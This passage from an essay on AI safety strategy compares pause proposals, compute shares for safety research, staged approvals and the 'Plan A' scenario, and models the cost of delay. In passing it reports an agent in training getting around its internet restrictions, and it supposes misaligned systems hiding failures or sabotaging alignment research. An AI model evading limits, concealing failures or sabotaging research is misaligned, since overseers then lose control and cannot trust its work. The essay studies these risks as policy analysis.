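The company may face the same problem again with the next generation. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, argues that such delays would add up. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and restart some training runs with a different design. Making a model safe may also require longer training. He thinks a few months in total would probably not be enough, partly because a misaligned system could hide the most serious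 failures until it was too late to fix them. Four delays of 9.6 months would add up to more than three years.

### What the companies have promised and done

Cotra thinks that if the companies' plan to use AI for safety fails, the most likely reason is that they won't move enough AI labor to it. She told 80,000 Hours that a company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very capable human workers might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. That could be more safety labor than it had before and still be far too little for the pace of development. The company would be under pressure from competitors to use the rest to stay ahead.

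When Cotra gave the interview in October 2025, none of the leading companies had said what share of their AI labor would go to safety, and it isn't clear that any has since. The later plans from OpenAI and Anthropic set goals and dates for what AI systems should be able to do, but a company could meet such goals while devoting a thousandth of its AI labor to safety. A percentage alone wouldn't be enough either, as OpenAI's disputed promise of 20 percent of its computing power showed.

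*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that companies commit a fixed share of computing power to automated safety research and let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. In the example above, an extra month would let the team finish about 28 percent of its work instead of 20 percent, but most of the gap would remain.

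Rivals could agree to devote half their computing power to safety so that none fell behind. Cotra expects such a contract to conflict with antitrust law. A government could require this split instead, but someone would have to decide what counts as safety research, and auditors would need far more technical knowledge than regulators have now. She would like companies to raise the share gradually as their systems improve, because large companies find sudden changes hard. She also wants them to report how much human labor, AI running time and fine-tuning go to safety and to capabilities.

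Kokotajlo suggests a simpler limit, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research and development. Regulators wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, but the two would compete for the same 20 percent. Exempting safety research would prevent this but would require regulators to define it.

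Commercial incentives will produce some safety work without any of these rules. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies invest in safety because it helps their brand and prevents their AI systems from causing damage, and that these incentives largely determine how much they spend. If outsiders do similar work, the overall level of safety may not change much. More ambitious safety research or political advocacy is more likely to change it. Cheap AI labor could also change little if companies use it to prevent embarrassing incidents at lower cost and leave the harder alignment problems alone.

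OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until late August. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests, paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and moved staff to security, reliability and privacy.

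These steps show that a company can stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. They are much weaker evidence that it would spend the time on alignment research, since the immediate aim was to prevent more incidents. Moving staff also doesn't show what share of AI labor goes to safety. OpenAI's September pause shows a further difficulty, since AI agents need tools to run experiments and a ban on tool use would also keep the company's best models from doing most safety research. Carlsmith argues that rules for slowing down need to let researchers use sufficiently capable AI systems and enough computing power to run them.

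He distinguishes two ways a single company can hold back. If it is ahead, it can "burn a lead" by spending its head start on safety. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can therefore still burn a lead, but it no longer promises to drop out. Its policy would give safety researchers little extra time in a close race, when they would need it most.

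### A plan that could excuse a race

Some critics fear that the promise of AI safety labor gives companies an excuse to race and draws effort away from restraint. Carlsmith replies mainly to people who would give up technical work and campaign only for an international ban. He thinks this is a mistake because technical work on alignment improves humanity's chances in many plausible futures, with or without much restraint. Technical work can also strengthen the case for restraint. He accepts that focusing on a ban would make more sense for someone who was highly confident that humanity could survive only with a ban lasting decades, but he doesn't think people should be that confident.

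Carlsmith doesn't offer AI labor as a substitute for restraint either. Some opponents of slowing down admit that humanity might need more time to survive, and he says that if it does, their plan amounts to dying.

This is a good answer to the claim that safety researchers must choose between the two approaches, but it doesn't stop a company from misusing the plan. The company in the example could truthfully announce that AI had doubled the speed of its safety research, even though 80 percent of the work would still be unfinished when the next system arrived. Misusing the plan this way would be harder if the company had to say in advance which safety results the next step required, and outsiders could check whether it had them.

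### When to slow down

Carlsmith's case for saving restraint until the useful-but-safe window is that AI labor could then use the time. Suppose the world will accept only one two-year pause. Fifty people could do 200 researcher-years of safety research in an early pause, when AI doubles their speed, and 1,000 in a later one, when AI makes them ten times as fast.

Whether the later pause is better depends on how much work the problem needs. If it needs 150 researcher-years, an early pause is enough, and waiting adds risk without any benefit. If it needs 600, only the later pause is enough, but developers may never stop for it. If the early pause is certain to happen, waiting is better only if the chance that developers will stop later is higher than the chance that an early pause would be enough.

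The assumption that the world can have only one pause may also be wrong. Carlsmith suggests that an early slowdown could make a later one easier, in which case the world might get both. A full-speed race would build momentum that makes stopping harder.

An early pause also has drawbacks. Kokotajlo points out that the world would keep building chips while development is paused. If the agreement then collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go faster than before. Cotra prefers slow progress to a complete stop for a similar reason.

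On the other hand, waiting to pause could make the world more dangerous in ways unrelated to misalignment. Carlsmith mentions that AI may give more people access to biological weapons faster than defenses improve. He counts this as an argument for pausing earlier, if at all.

The choice is less stark once AI systems can do useful research. At Anthropic they could by August 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development, by Anthropic's own index. A slowdown from that point could use considerable AI labor, even if later systems would be more useful. How much AI systems could safely do would depend partly on preparation. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* says that developers who want this kind of plan to work should do a lot of alignment research in advance. Even someone who wants to save the pause for later therefore has a reason to start that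 research early.

### Staged approvals and Plan A

Carlsmith favors staged approvals, which let a project take its next step once it can show the step is safe enough. Researchers therefore wouldn't have to solve alignment in a single pause, and AI systems would do much of the alignment research needed for each approval. Regulators would also weigh the downsides of waiting each time. If projects outside the agreement were catching up, for example, regulators might have to accept a lower safety standard than they would like.

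The main rival proposal, "Plan A" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is more specific about dates. In this scenario, which the group recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, since it lets each country take time over safety without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

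Plan A has four principles:

- Buy time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research.
- Make research transparent. Developers would publish how they design, train and align their models, while customers' use of the models would stay private.
- Spread AI widely. Other companies and countries would be able to catch up with the leaders.
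- Keep progress reversible. If the agreement collapsed, data centers built since it began would be destroyed, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power.

*Plan A by AI 2040* describes a scenario in which AI development slows throughout and then nearly stops around 2035, once AI systems match the best human experts. These systems still do an enormous amount of work. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. AI labor therefore remains plentiful under the ban on intelligence explosions, but much less of it goes into building stronger AI.

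*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that AI systems would help more with alignment research, government and planning as they became better aligned, and that people would hand control to them only once they were certain the systems were fully aligned. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, as capable as humans and thinking 100 times as fast, could solve it in a few years.

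| | Carlsmith's staged approvals | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When development stops | At any level where a developer can't show that the next step is safe enough | Near-total pause around 2035, after years of slower progress |
| Who sees the research | Within one country, a neutral regulator that keeps companies' secrets | Everyone |
| What AI labor does | Helps produce the alignment research needed for each approval | Helps with alignment, government and planning, and does most other work |
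| What comes after the pause | The next stage of development, under the same rules | Superintelligence around 2040, if alignment is solved |

Plan A would leave few research secrets to protect, which addresses Carlsmith's problem of how rival countries could approve each other's projects without exposing secrets. It would also make safety research easier to check and share. But the leading country would have to deliberately give up much of its lead, and Carlsmith expects its security officials to resist this strongly.

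Both plans also require AI researchers that people can trust, or at least use safely, before the most dangerous systems arrive. Kokotajlo's billion AI researchers must already be aligned and honest. Carlsmith's approach is less demanding at first because he would start with systems restricted so that they can't do great harm. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by the planned date.

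Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and he expects people will not solve the problem in time. Semafor reports that the plan has drawn criticism from people who want faster development and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

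### When another year is worth it

Delay also leads to more deaths if safe superintelligence would have cured diseases or prevented other disasters. Carlsmith weighs this harm against the benefit of more time for safety. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He also assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe that doesn't involve AI, which comes to about 10 percent over a century.

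To a first approximation, another year of delay is worthwhile when:

fall in misalignment risk during the year > background risk during the year

Delay would therefore have to reduce misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. The lower figure applies to someone concerned only with the survival of civilization, and the higher figure to someone concerned with people alive today. Carlsmith thinks reductions of this size would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, especially if the initial risk is fairly high.

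In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they would generally benefit from only a short slowdown, perhaps a few years at most, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. He assumes these people have 40 years left on average, which gives a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. His conclusion can hold even if the initial chance of catastrophe is 99 percent, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly delay reduces that chance. Carlsmith thinks 2.5 percent is too high and that leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission.

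AI labor affects the result by changing how quickly the risk falls. Suppose misalignment risk starts at 20 percent, and researchers remove 25 percent of the remaining risk each year without much AI help, or 60 percent with AI help. The table shows how long people would wait under the simple rule and how much risk would be left.

| Background risk per year | Little AI help | Much AI help |
|---|---|---|
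| 2.5 percent (Bostrom's figure) | 3 years, 8.4 percent left | 2 years, 3.2 percent left |
| 0.75 percent (Carlsmith's figure for individuals) | 7 years, 2.7 percent left | 4 years, 0.5 percent left |
| 0.1 percent (Carlsmith's figure for civilization) | 14 years, 0.4 percent left | 6 years, 0.1 percent left |

In this example, good AI labor makes the first year of delay much more valuable, because the risk falls by 12 points instead of 5. But it makes a very long delay less worthwhile, since little risk remains after a few years. People who care mainly about those alive today and people who care mainly about future generations would then disagree less about how long to wait. If AI systems sabotaged the research or couldn't do it, the risk would fall more slowly and there would be less reason for each year of delay, unless people found another way to make progress.

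AI labor can change the background risk too. Systems that improved medicine or pandemic defenses would make waiting less harmful, but waiting would become more dangerous if other people used AI to develop biological weapons.

The calculation assumes that a slowdown covers every relevant developer, that people start and end it rationally, and that it has no harmful side effects. It also assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the background risks completely. Carlsmith stresses that real restraint would be far from this ideal. It could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and the calculation leaves out these harms. But the calculation is still a reason not to demand near-certainty before development resumes, since at some point the risk from waiting another year would exceed the benefit.

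Projects that evade the agreement may end the delay sooner than would be best under either calculation. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The pause might slow algorithmic progress, but secret AI labor might speed it up. If the rate doubled, the larger project would catch up in about 13 months. Developers may therefore have to do most of the useful safety work in the first year or two, so they need the AI researchers, computing power and tests ready when the pause begins.
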